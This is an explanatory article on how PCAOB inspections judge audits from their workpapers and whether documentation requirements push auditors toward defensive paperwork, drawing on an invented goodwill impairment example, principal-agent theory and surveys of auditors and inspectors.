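# Documentation-driven defensive auditing under PCAOB inspection

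## How PCAOB inspectors judge an audit from its file

Defensive auditing is work that an auditor does or documents mainly to withstand a later review, rather than to reduce the chance of missing a misstatement (an error or fraud in a company's financial statements). In the United States, the review auditors expect is usually an inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors judge a finished audit mostly by reading the audit file, or workpapers, in which the auditors recorded their work. Many auditors say they have responded by writing more, adding checklists and spending more hours to satisfy inspectors. People still disagree about whether this has improved audits or only their documentation.

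Public companies must by law have independent accountants audit their financial statements every year. The accountants examine the evidence for the figures "on a test basis", according to the audit profession's own *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (Center for Audit Quality, 2012). They then give a written opinion on whether the statements are fair "in all material respects", meaning free of any misstatement big enough to change a reader's decision. For larger companies, they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting. Until the early 2000s, the profession checked its own members through a peer review every three years. According to Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, critics thought these reviews were too lenient and too weak to punish poor work. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley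 Act of 2002.

In an invented example, a listed manufacturer once bought a packaging business for more than its separate assets were worth, and it carries the excess on its balance sheet as goodwill. Each year management must test the goodwill for impairment by checking whether the business is still worth its value on the books. That value is $500 million, including $200 million of goodwill. Management expects the business to produce $27 million of cash next year, growing by 4 percent a year forever, and discounts future cash at 9 percent. The formula for a growing perpetuity gives a value of 27 / (0.09 − 0.04) = $540 million, so there is no loss to report. With growth of 3 percent, it gives 27 / (0.09 − 0.03) = $450 million, and the company must write off $50 million. Real models forecast several years one by one, but they can be just as sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Nobody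 can look up the right growth rate, so the auditor has to judge whether 4 percent is reasonable, and an inspector may later have to judge whether the auditor had good grounds.

### From selection to report

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 issuers (companies with publicly held securities), and generally at least once every three years if they audit fewer. According to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025), staff inspected over 230 firms and reviewed over 900 audit engagements in 2024. Inspectors still don't review most audits. Bhaskar estimates that they reached roughly nine percent of US issuers in 2018. The PCAOB reported about 700 inspected audits, some 170 of them for non-US issuers, and the remaining 530 equal 8.8 percent of about 6,010 US public companies. Inspectors also normally read only some areas of each audit they select.

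Firms have no say in which of their audits the PCAOB inspects. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that staff choose most audits by judging where a material misstatement is most likely, considering industry trends, changes in a company's market value and the inspection history of the firm and the partner. Staff pick the rest at random to make selection less predictable. PCAOB chairman Logothetis, who wants to shift inspections towards firms' quality control systems, calls the result a "non-statistical sample" (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, June 2026). One cannot simply project a firm's results onto its uninspected audits.

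Inspectors then choose areas within the audit, favouring complex or significant ones and those where they keep finding faults. Goodwill is a likely choice, since accounting estimates and fair value measurements are among the PCAOB's common findings. According to the Center for Audit Quality, the firm learns beforehand which audits, and which parts of them, the inspectors will examine. It usually learns too late to tidy the file, because auditors must close the file within 14 days of releasing their report.

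The inspectors read the workpapers on the packaging business and interview the people who did the work, at the firm or sometimes from their own offices. If they find no record of a procedure they believe the standards required, they let the team describe any work it did but did not document. Under the PCAOB's 2026 inspection procedures, inspectors who still see a potential deficiency discuss it with the firm and may look at further documentation. If that does not settle the matter, they send a comment form, a written statement of the problem, and the firm may answer in writing. The inspectors might write that the team did not evaluate the 4 percent growth rate, and the firm might reply by pointing to an industry forecast elsewhere in the file. The PCAOB weighs the reply and decides whether the matter goes into the inspection report.

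Part I of that report is public. It leaves out the company's name, giving a letter such as "Issuer A" and usually the industry sector instead, and has three divisions:

- Part I.A covers audits in which, in the Board's view, the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it issued it. A firm's deficiency rate is the share of its inspected audits with such a finding.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules.
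- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence from the client.

A Part I.A finding on the packaging business would concern the evidence the auditor had on the day of the opinion. It would not establish that the goodwill was overstated. The PCAOB acknowledges that this is because inspectors have only what the auditor kept and what the company disclosed publicly, with no direct access to the company's management or books. According to Bhaskar, they assess whether the audit complied with the standards, not whether its outcome proved accurate. The finding would therefore stand even if the packaging business grew at 5 percent for the next decade, and the business could also collapse after an audit that the inspectors had passed.

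Part II covers the firm's quality control system, the policies and checks it uses to produce sound audits. Inspectors look at how the firm evaluates and pays partners, accepts clients and monitors its own work. They also ask whether faults in individual audits share a cause. Several weak goodwill audits, for example, might result from poor guidance from head office. By law, the Board can publish these criticisms only if the firm fails to resolve them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. According to the Center for Audit Quality, firms typically respond with new audit manuals and more training, so a criticism that began with the audit of one packaging business can change how the whole firm audits goodwill.

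### What the file must contain

Inspectors measure the file against *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, formerly Auditing Standard No. 3. Its main requirement is that the file contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what procedures the team performed, when and how extensively it performed them, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the date of each.

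The 2004 appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* explains that the Board took this test from government auditing. Reviewers at the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, had long judged audits they took no part in, and PCAOB inspectors were about to do the same. Some commenters on the draft said that only a partner with many years of experience could follow all the work in a file. The Board instead required only someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting and auditing issues. That person may know nothing about the packaging business beyond what the team wrote.

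Under AS 1215, work that involves more judgment, such as auditing accounting estimates, needs "commensurately more extensive documentation", so the growth rate needs a fuller record than a bank balance. On significant issues, the auditor must also keep information that contradicts the final conclusion. If the team found a credible forecast of 2 percent growth, the file should include the forecast and what the team did about it. Initials beside each step of an audit programme are generally not enough on their own to show that the work was done. But the Board said in 2004 that auditors need not record every conversation or interim conclusion.

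Under the 2003 draft, which borrowed a rule from California law, missing documentation created a rebuttable presumption that the auditor had not done the work. Commenters feared the presumption's effect in court and complained that nobody could rebut it in practice if oral explanation could never suffice. The Board dropped the presumption language but kept most of the burden on the auditor. If doubt arises after the file has closed, the auditor must demonstrate with "persuasive other evidence" that the procedures and evidence were sufficient and the conclusions appropriate. Oral explanation alone does not qualify, though the auditor may use it to clarify other written evidence. The version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on December 15, 2026 leaves this rule and the experienced-auditor test unchanged.

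The Board's reasons are that memories fade, staff leave, and people find it hard to reconstruct in March what they did the previous January. Under the rule, interviews can clarify the written record but not replace it. For example, a manager can explain to inspectors what a cryptic note on the growth rate means, but if there is no note or other written trace, even an honest explanation will not be enough.

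### Three faults behind one sentence

Suppose inspectors find three things in the goodwill file: management's model, a tick beside each line of arithmetic, and one sentence on the growth rate, "Discussed with management; 4% appears reasonable." An auditor who challenged the rate thoroughly could have written that sentence, and so could one who simply accepted it.

Perhaps nobody tested the growth rate. A junior auditor may have recalculated the model and found the arithmetic correct, matched the first year's cash to the company's budget, and copied down management's view of the rest.

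The team may instead have done the work badly, comparing the 4 percent with a published forecast for packaging worldwide when this business sells cartons in one region, where its sales have grown by 1 percent a year. If the team had recorded the comparison in full, an inspector who knew the industry could have spotted the mismatch from the file. Good documentation exposes bad work of this sort, which is an argument for requiring it. But this file contains only the one sentence, so the inspector cannot see that any comparison took place.

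In the last case the team did the work well but did not record it. A manager compared ten years of the unit's sales growth with two regional forecasts, and all the figures were close to 4 percent. The firm's valuation specialist calculated that growth would have to fall below 3.6 percent before the company had to take a write-off (27 / 0.054 = 500). They discussed the results and agreed that management's figure was reasonable.

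Under AS 1215, an audit in which a specialist did the testing but left it out of the file is treated differently from one in which nobody tested anything only if the firm has persuasive other evidence of the work. The standard doesn't list what counts as such evidence, but the specialist's dated spreadsheet and an email to the manager would be obvious candidates. If they prove that the testing was done, the firm considers adding a note to the file with the date, the author and the reason for the addition. The remaining deficiency is in documentation, which would fit Part I.B under the PCAOB's definitions. If the specialist has left and the spreadsheet is gone, the firm must proceed as it would for an omitted procedure, and the audit may well end up in Part I.A with the one in which nobody tested anything. A Part I.A finding can therefore result from missing work, poor work, or good work that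 the firm can no longer prove. Treating the number of such findings as the number of bad audits assumes that the last group is small.

### Telling defence from improvement

Suppose the firm receives a Part I.A finding on the packaging goodwill, and the partner, whose pay and standing may suffer, does not want another. Next year's team could complete a forty-line checklist, paste in pages from an industry report, restate management's case in a long memo and add a signature. Or it could find forecasts for the right region, calculate the break-even growth rate and press management on why 4 percent is likelier than 3. The first approach is defensive auditing if the team fills in the checklist for the inspector's benefit and nothing on it would lead the team to object to a wrong growth rate. The second is better auditing, though both take hours, add to the file and might satisfy the next inspector.

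Commenters on the 2003 draft of the documentation standard warned that an unqualified duty to document would increase the volume of documentation but not its quality. The Board held that good documentation improves the audit work itself, partly because supervisors can check work that is written down. The Board's summary of the exchange cites no measurements for either view, and both can be true. A manager who must write down a break-even growth rate has to calculate it first, even if the only motive is fear of the inspector.

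Hours, fees, page counts and falling deficiency rates cannot distinguish defensive auditing from better auditing, but evidence on misstatements caught could. In an experiment, a researcher might give auditors a goodwill case in which the facts support 3 percent growth and management claims 4 percent, tell half of them to expect an inspection, and compare how often each half objects. The experiment also needs a case in which 4 percent is right, because otherwise an auditor who demands a write-off at every doubt would appear to perform well. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true growth rate, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as restatements, in which companies correct financial statements they have already published. Restatements arrive late and omit errors that nobody found.

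Where the extra work goes can also help distinguish defensive auditing from better auditing, because defensive work should follow the risk of inspection and better auditing should follow the risk of misstatement. The PCAOB selects mostly by risk of misstatement, so extra hours on the packaging goodwill could be defensive work or better auditing. Researchers can tell them apart only where the two risks differ, for instance in an area that inspectors favour and companies seldom get wrong, or in a doubtful estimate at a company that inspectors are unlikely to pick. Interviews with auditors can reveal motive, which hours and fees do not. They are weaker evidence of results, since an auditor who filled in the checklist purely for the inspector may not know whether doing so also helped find a problem.

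## Why inspecting files can shift effort from judgment to paperwork

An auditor with a spare hour on the packaging goodwill could question management about the growth rate or write up the questioning the team has already done. Inspectors can check the write-up far more easily than they can check how hard anyone thought. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model jobs like this, in which a principal wants an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. Paying for results then tends to make the agent work harder and also shift attention towards whatever the principal measures.

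Holmstrom and Milgrom start with schoolteachers. Critics fear that if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without any care, and that care and speed draw on the same stock of attention. Even the smallest bonus for speed then leads the builder to stop taking care, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

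A fixed price works only because the builder will take some care without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to some point, and will divide that effort as the principal wishes if no task pays better than another. Auditors have further reasons to care, such as conscience and the fear of a lawsuit over a missed misstatement, so nobody should expect inspections to drive judgment to zero. For less extreme cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward, α, for a measured task when the principal cannot measure the other task at all:

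α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost to the agent rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it rises with effort on the other task. Noise in the measure (σ²) and the agent's risk aversion (ρ) are in the denominator, so increasing either makes the reward smaller.

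For audit files, the sign of C₁₂ matters most. If B₁ = 1, B₂ = 3 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, doing one task makes the other harder. The numerator is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the principal should if anything discourage the measured task. If the ratio is −0.5, doing one task makes the other easier. The numerator is then 2.5, and the principal should reward the measured task more than its own value would justify. This second case applies to auditing only if writing makes thinking easier for the auditor, because C₁₂ describes how the tasks interact in the agent's costs. It is not enough that investors may well find a record more useful when good judgment lies behind it.

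### The spare hour in numbers

The following example is invented, except that the chance of inspection is Bhaskar's estimate of roughly nine percent. An hour of inquiry is worth m × r × L × p′ to the auditor:

- m = 0.02 is the chance that the financial statements contain a material misstatement.
- r = 0.5 is the chance that the misstatement comes to light if the auditor misses it.
- L = 100 is what that would cost the auditor, in any unit of money.
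- p′ = 0.004 is the amount by which the hour raises the chance of catching it.

An hour of judgment is worth 0.004. An hour of documentation is worth q × F × s′, where q = 0.09 is the chance of inspection, F = 10 is the loss from a finding in the same unit, and s′ = 0.01 is the amount by which the hour raises the chance of passing. That comes to 0.009, which is more than 0.004, so the auditor spends the hour on documentation, even though the loss from a missed misstatement that surfaced would be ten times the loss from a finding.

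These are the returns to one more hour. Auditors will probably fill the worst gaps in a file first, so s′ should fall as they add documentation. Once it drops below about 0.0044, an hour of inquiry again benefits the auditor more than an hour of paperwork. The auditor therefore moves some hours to paperwork and keeps others for judgment.

Suppose that inspectors also test the judgment, perhaps by asking the manager why 4 percent growth is more likely than 3, and that an hour of inquiry therefore raises the chance of passing by 0.006. That hour then returns 0.004 + 0.09 × 10 × 0.006 = 0.0094, slightly more than an hour of paperwork. Holmstrom and Milgrom note something similar in factories, where employers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality closely.

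Heavier penalties could undo this. If the penalty for a finding doubles to 20, the return is 0.0148 on inquiry and 0.018 on documentation, so the auditor goes back to documentation. The same happens if the penalty stays at 10 and the chance of inspection rises above 10 percent. An hour of documentation still does more than an hour of inquiry to help the file pass inspection, and a larger penalty makes that difference matter more. Inspectors would have to make inquiry count for at least as much as documentation to remove the problem at every penalty level.

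Selecting audits for inspection by risk somewhat reduces the shift from judgment to paperwork. But if one client has twice another's risk of misstatement and twice its chance of inspection, the returns to judgment and paperwork both double, and whichever was higher stays higher. The advantage of paperwork over judgment is greatest where inspections are frequent and misstatements are rare.

### How writing could improve judgment

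When the Board adopted its documentation standard, it assumed that writing helps auditors catch misstatements. The example assumes that an hour of writing doesn't, but there is a good case for the Board's view. Someone who has to justify 4 percent in writing may find no reasons for it, or may find that two figures are inconsistent, such as a discount rate that excludes inflation and a growth forecast that includes it. Two colleagues who agree in conversation can easily miss this. If the writer misses it too, a reviewing partner may notice, provided the file gives the sources of both figures.

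Requiring detailed records can also deter auditors from skipping work. A junior auditor can tick a box beside "growth rate compared with forecasts" without opening a forecast. If the file must name the forecasts and give their figures, the junior has to make the comparison or invent evidence, and inventing evidence takes effort and could end a career.

In the example, m × r × L equals 1, so any gain in detection raises the auditor's return by the same amount. If an hour of writing raised the chance of detection by 0.005, compared with 0.004 for an hour of inquiry, an auditor who wrote purely out of fear of the inspector would still be using the hour in the way that best protected investors. If writing raised it by only 0.001, investors would lose when the auditor wrote instead of inquiring, though less than the multitask argument suggests.

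Psychologists have studied a related question by comparing process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that the laboratory evidence mostly favours process. In the experiments they reviewed, people who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, gave probabilities that better matched the facts and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing investments. One proposed reason is that people worry less when a defensible method will protect them from blame for bad luck. Another is that demanding good results does not help people achieve them.

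Auditors have shown some of the same benefits. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, professional auditors assessed the risk that each of 20 inventory items would become obsolete. Some expected to have to explain their judgments in a review, and the rest were told that their answers were anonymous. The auditors who expected the review agreed with one another more and had more insight into their own judgments. But greater agreement doesn't show that their judgments were more accurate, because auditors who had all guessed what a reviewer wanted to hear would also agree.

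### When auditors know what will pass

Patil and colleagues have a similar worry about the experiments as a whole. Participants usually did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they looked for reasoning that almost anyone would accept, and this made them more even-handed. In organisations with settled ideas about good procedure, people can instead do what they know the evaluator approves of, and Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability can then lead them to conform to poor practices.

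PCAOB inspections seem closer to the second case, because auditors have a written standard, published findings, comment forms and colleagues who have been through inspections. A firm that received a finding for insufficient work on growth rates has a fair idea of what to add next year. But it cannot look up an approved growth rate, so some of the uncertainty that improved people's thinking in the laboratory remains.

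The type of task may also matter. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but helped on tasks that required an overall judgment. Recalculating a goodwill model is an analytical task, while deciding whether 4 percent is believable seems closer to the second type, because it depends on the state of the industry, management's record and many other loosely related facts.

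Audit researchers disagree about whether inspections hold auditors accountable for outcomes or for process. In *An accountability framework for financial statement auditors and related research questions*, Peecher, Solomon and Trotman (2013) conclude that regulators mostly penalise auditors rather than reward them, and mainly for audit outcomes rather than for how they reached their judgments. Bhaskar's account of inspectors who check compliance rather than outcomes fits PCAOB inspections better. But inspectors see the auditor's reasoning mostly through the file, so auditors are held accountable largely for how they document their process.

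Another problem is that inspections don't reward excellent work. If an adequate file and an excellent one both avoid a finding, the inspection gives the auditor no reason to keep questioning management once the file is adequate. Peecher and colleagues doubt that the current system suits either auditors making judgments or inspectors evaluating those judgments. Bhaskar suggests that researchers test whether adding rewards for high-quality audits to the existing penalties would reduce the harm that inspections can do.

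### Compliance from fear and from trust

How auditors respond may also depend on what they think of the regulator. In *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) developed the "slippery slope" framework to explain why people pay their taxes. In this framework, compliance rises with the authority's power, meaning taxpayers' belief that it can catch and punish evasion, and with trust, meaning the general opinion that it works for the common good. Power leads people to comply because they have weighed the odds of getting caught (enforced compliance), while trust leads them to comply because they feel an obligation (voluntary compliance).

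Power and trust also affect each other. Honest taxpayers may take frequent or inquisitorial audits as a sign that the authority thinks they are cheats. They then trust it less and feel more entitled to withhold some tax. The authority responds with a more thorough audit, which they take as confirmation of its distrust. But power can build trust when honest people see the authority catch fraudsters. Kirchler and colleagues think the downward spiral starts more easily because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

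The tax evidence they review is mixed. In one field experiment, a threat of "close examination" raised compliance among low- and middle-income taxpayers but lowered it among high-income taxpayers. Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher (2014), in *Cooperative tax compliance*, later wrote that a growing body of research supported the framework, though this is partly Kirchler's assessment of his own idea.

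The framework needs some adjustment to fit auditing. A tax office collects the same money whether a taxpayer pays willingly or out of fear. In an audit, fear can make the auditor do whatever inspectors can check, but how hard the auditor presses management over the 4 percent depends much more on willingness. A loss of trust could therefore harm the audit without leaving any sign in the file. *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process* (Johnson, Keune and Winchel, 2019) applied the framework to interviews with 20 experienced auditors and concluded that US auditors comply because they fear enforcement, not because they agree with the PCAOB. That makes defensive work more plausible, though fear can also lead auditors to do better audits.

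Auditors are unlikely to all respond to inspections in the same way. Prinz, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2014), in *The slippery slope framework on tax compliance*, wrote a mathematical version of the framework with two groups of taxpayers, one inclined to comply and one inclined to evade. If audit firms similarly employ both conscientious auditors and corner-cutters, inspections could force the corner-cutters to do work they would have skipped while teaching the conscientious auditors to write for the inspector. These effects could offset each other, so the average quality of audits might hardly change even if both groups changed a great deal.

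### Making work auditable

Paperwork can also grow without anyone deliberately weighing how to spend each hour. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society* (first published in 1997), argued that organisations reshape their work so that outsiders can audit it, and that audits impose their own values, often with harmful effects that nobody intended. Much of his argument concerned the British public sector, which had borrowed its methods of checking from financial auditing. Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, describe British universities where staff had to create paper trails, records and minutes for outside auditors, while targets such as efficiency savings drew their time away from teaching, research and the care of students. They are describing their own experience and do not measure whether teaching got worse. PCAOB inspections apply the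 same kind of checking to financial auditors themselves.

Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tries to explain why people keep producing records they complain about. He focuses on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider trace a reported result back to the work behind it. In his model, people who build these trails every day come to treat the resulting accounts as the facts, even when they know how much the accounts leave out. They also start to produce records that no rule requires. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this model as his answer to critics of the original thesis.

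The shift from judgment to paperwork might start when an audit firm adds a growth-rate form to its goodwill template. The firm would probably use the form for every client, even those whose audits inspectors were unlikely to pick. After a few years, a junior auditor who had never worked without the form might think that challenging management meant completing it.

Power thinks audit trails can also be useful, because they can give a value some practical force inside an organisation. In an example he takes from the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, health economists had promoted the idea of the cost of patient care, but only accounting made it a working fact in organisations. Professional scepticism may need similar support, and requiring a break-even growth rate could provide some of it.

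### What each theory predicts

Supporters and critics of documentation could accept the same reasoning about how auditors use a spare hour, but they would still disagree about how much an hour of writing helps auditors catch misstatements and where that hour comes from. If the team's hours are fixed, writing takes time from inquiry. If the firm adds hours, the team can keep up its inquiry, but either the client pays a higher fee or the firm earns less profit.

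| What the extra writing does | Total hours | Fees | Missed misstatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces inquiry and does not help detection | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rise |
| Comes on top of inquiry and does not help detection | Rise | Rise if the client pays | Unchanged |
| Comes on top of inquiry and helps detection | Rise | Rise if the client pays | Fall |

The same firm could fit different rows at different times. In the months after year-end, when a team has no spare time, extra documentation is more likely to displace inquiry. A large firm with a rich client can add staff instead.

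The theories also differ about where the paperwork should appear. If auditors weigh returns as in the multitask model, they will write most on the audits and areas they expect inspectors to choose. If Power is right, templates and habit will spread the paperwork to audits that inspectors are unlikely to see.

Heavier penalties for findings would provide another test, at least when a team's hours are fixed. If writing does little for detection and inspectors reward it more than inquiry, heavier penalties should lead auditors to write fuller files and miss more misstatements. Files should also be fuller if an hour of writing improves detection more than the hour of inquiry it replaces, but auditors should then miss fewer misstatements.

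## What auditors and inspectors say changed

In interviews and surveys, auditors tend to say that PCAOB inspections have improved audits, but also that much of the extra work is for show. Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019) report both views in *PCAOB Inspections*, which draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews conducted between 2012 and 2017. They asked auditors of various ranks and firms how they anticipated an inspection, what it was like and how they coped with the result.

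Respondents saw the inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury. They cared so much about passing inspections that firms had adopted practices such as excessive documentation and a box-ticking approach that left auditors thinking less critically. Westermann and colleagues call these practices "functionally stupid", a term from organisation studies for routines that run smoothly because people have stopped asking what they are for.

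Some respondents also believed that people were becoming good auditors at the expense of being good accountants, meaning that they now knew more about audit procedure and less about how accounting rules apply to a company's figures. In the invented goodwill case, a team might complete every step on the growth rate and not notice that management had left a $60 million factory out of the packaging business's book value. The true book value would be $560 million, so the company would have to write off $20 million even at 4 percent growth. Westermann and colleagues warn that neglect of technical accounting could eventually make audits inadequate.

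Auditors can report firsthand that their firm made a checklist compulsory, but it is much harder for them to tell from inside one team whether the checklist improved audits or dulled people's thinking. Their complaints about its effects therefore deserve as much caution as their praise.

### More writing, more training, more testing

The most complete count of what firms changed comes from Hanlon and Shroff (2022), *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, which surveyed 170 inspectors at audit regulators in 20 countries, 27 percent of those regulators' inspection staff. The 37 questions covered topics including how often auditors reacted to inspectors' feedback in particular ways.

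| Auditors' response to feedback | Inspectors who see it "frequently" or "very frequently" |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Firm-wide training | 83% |
| More audit work or testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of management's estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the firm's own reviews of audit quality | 62% |
| Removal of weaker partners from public company audits | 39% |
| Changes to controls over auditors' independence | 38% |
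| Changes to how the firm pays partners | 30% |

Documentation ranks first, but it leads training by only three percentage points, or about five of the 170 inspectors. It leads testing by 22 points, a gap too large to dismiss.

Some of that lead may come from what inspectors can see. They spend much of their time reading files, so they easily notice an increase in documentation. An inspector has no extra testing to report if a manager questions the 4 percent growth rate harder than last year but writes nothing down. If the manager instead writes three pages about questioning the team had always done, the inspector may count it as both more documentation and more testing. The 64 percent figure for testing could therefore be too low or too high.

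Nearly two-thirds of the inspectors regularly saw more testing, and the same share saw auditors examine management's estimates more closely, which suggests that firms did more than add documentation. But the answers cover only how often each response occurs, so a firm that added one hour of testing and forty hours of documentation to every audit would count as having increased both.

Asked more generally, 78 percent of inspectors said that auditors frequently adjusted their procedures after an inspection, and 46 percent said that auditors frequently adjusted the firm's culture or "tone at the top", the example its leaders set. Hanlon and Shroff also found that inspectors from the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose regulators best represent the PCAOB's type of oversight, reported changes to procedures and quality control more often than inspectors elsewhere.

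Dowling, Knechel and Moroney (2018), in *Public Oversight of Audit Firms*, found from partners' accounts that Australian firms had made more checklists compulsory so that inspectors could see audit teams complying. Some partners were concerned that firms were redesigning audits to minimise inspection risk (the risk that an inspection harms the auditor), and not necessarily to improve the audits.

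The study used interviews conducted in 2012–13 with four regulators and 11 partners from the four largest firms and from mid-sized ones, according to Monash Business School's *Regulator's tough love is a slippery slope* (2018). The partners were talking about the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), not the PCAOB. Moroney summarises the message they took from ASIC as "if it's not documented, then it is assumed it has not been done". This resembles the presumption that the PCAOB dropped from its own standard, and the two regimes probably feel alike to a partner deciding how much to write.

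Moroney also thinks that partners who are anxious about inspections will dwell on fine detail and on clients in areas that ASIC considers risky, so clients with other risks may get less attention than they should. That would be a serious problem, but she infers it from what the partners told her, and nobody measured where their attention went.

The Australian partners also complained that ASIC kept changing the areas it concentrated on. The changes may still have done some good, because a firm that doesn't know where inspectors will look next can't just prepare for last year's findings. By 2018 Moroney thought ASIC was paying more attention to auditors' professional judgments and less to counting documentation errors.

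### Estimates are harder to put on a checklist

Audits of estimates still had problems after auditors and regulators had invested heavily in improving them. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why. As the title indicates, they came to see these audits as verifying management's numbers, and they look for the explanation in institutional pressures on auditors.

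An audit team that only verifies management's numbers for the packaging goodwill leaves a neat record. If it builds its own forecast, it may reach a different figure and have to explain the disagreement in the file. Fear of inspection could therefore encourage teams to only verify, but it could also discourage them, because inspectors are more likely to fault a file that merely repeats management's case.

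The PCAOB later tightened its requirements for auditing estimates and for using specialists' work. The PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of New Requirements for Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2022) reports only limited early effects and no significant change in how teams conducted their audits. The largest firms may already have been doing most of what the new rules required, or it may be easier to change a firm's manual than to change how its auditors approach management's model.

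### Fixing the file afterwards

Hanlon and Shroff asked inspectors how often they thought auditors "fixed" archived files to prepare them for inspection. Only 8 percent answered "never" and 48 percent thought it was rare, which leaves as many as 44 percent who thought it happened more often. These figures reflect suspicions, not proven cases, and an inspector who has caught one firm may suspect the rest. But such tampering is purely defensive, because changes made after the auditor has signed the opinion cannot have helped anyone catch a misstatement before then.

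Auditors did similar things under the old peer reviews. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies, describes a survey by Russell and Armitage (2006) in which almost half of the reviewed firms said they had worked on the selected documents before handing them over. One in five had been able to choose which audit the reviewer would see, and most of those chose one with a low risk of criticism. PCAOB inspections took away the choice of audit, but firms still had a reason to want the file to look good.

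### What a finding can cost a partner

A firm that wants fewer findings can put pressure on the partners who sign the opinions. Thirty-nine percent of inspectors frequently saw firms take weaker partners off public company audits, which is a severe penalty because a partner who loses those clients may lose much of their standing in the firm. Thirty percent frequently saw firms change their policies on partners' pay, but Hanlon and Shroff's figures don't show how much money a partner stood to lose.

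Nanyang Technological University (2026), in Singapore, describes firms that explicitly gave audit quality much more weight in partners' performance ratings. In several cases, partners who missed a minimum standard of quality could no longer get a high overall rating, however well they did at everything else. It also warns that such reforms are difficult, because partners own the firm as well as work for it and their own pay is at stake.

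Whether this pressure improves audits depends on whether the firm rates partners mostly on inspection results or also on measures such as errors corrected before publication.

Johnson, Keune and Winchel interviewed 20 experienced auditors in the United States, who said that pressure to get a "clean" inspection report, one without findings, had substantially changed their audit procedures and their firms' quality control. The auditors also questioned parts of the inspection process and what inspectors expected of them.

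In 2025, PCAOB staff spoke with chairs of audit committees, the groups of company directors who appoint and supervise the auditor. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Releases Summary of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* (2026) reports that the chairs particularly liked auditors to keep them informed about problems arising during the audit and the status of inspections. A partner whose audit has an inspection finding may therefore have to explain it to the client as well as to the firm.

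### Guessing which audit comes next

In a 2009 study by Stefaniak and Houston, 62 percent of partners said they could anticipate which of their audits the PCAOB would inspect, or tried to. For their own firms' internal reviews, 63 percent said so. *Investigating the effects of post-audit review salience on auditor judgments*, a University of Alabama dissertation that built on the study, reports both figures. Each figure combines partners who can anticipate the choice with partners who only try, so the share who can predict an inspection may be much lower.

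The selection criteria give auditors some help in predicting which audits will be inspected. Besides the company's industry and the partner's inspection history, Center for Audit Quality (2019) lists significant operations in emerging markets and problems found in the firm's internal inspections. A partner whose last inspection went badly, and who now audits a company with a large business in such a market, might reasonably expect an inspection. A firm with only a few public clients has little need to predict which audits will be chosen, since the PCAOB may review all of them.

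Some of the work auditors do in anticipation of an inspection may be useful. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large firms' internal inspections, which audit teams can often predict. Teams concentrated their effort on the audits that reviewers later selected, and the extra effort made a good rating more likely. Aobdia and Petacchi also found some evidence that the clients' financial reporting improved in the inspection year. If the same happens with PCAOB inspections, a partner who adds hours only to protect a rating can still give that client's investors a better audit. Other clients would be worse off only if those hours were taken from their audits.

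Auditors may also learn from leaks which audits will be inspected. One-third of the inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff's survey said that auditors never improperly obtained confidential information about coming inspections, and 48 percent said that this rarely happened. Inspections seemed to improve audit quality less under regulators whose inspectors thought leaks were more common, as one would expect if firms save their best work for audits they know will be inspected.

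### Fear of the report, and arguments over it

Inspectors and auditors largely agree about why firms respond to inspection feedback. In Hanlon and Shroff's survey, 80 percent of inspectors, and 90 percent of those from the four countries with PCAOB-style oversight, agreed that auditors act on feedback because they don't want the inspection report to criticise their procedures. Fewer inspectors cited the risk of enforcement and fines (74 percent overall and 81 percent in those four countries). Inspectors also thought auditors respond because they see the regulator as authoritative and because regulators have a culture of looking for deficiencies.

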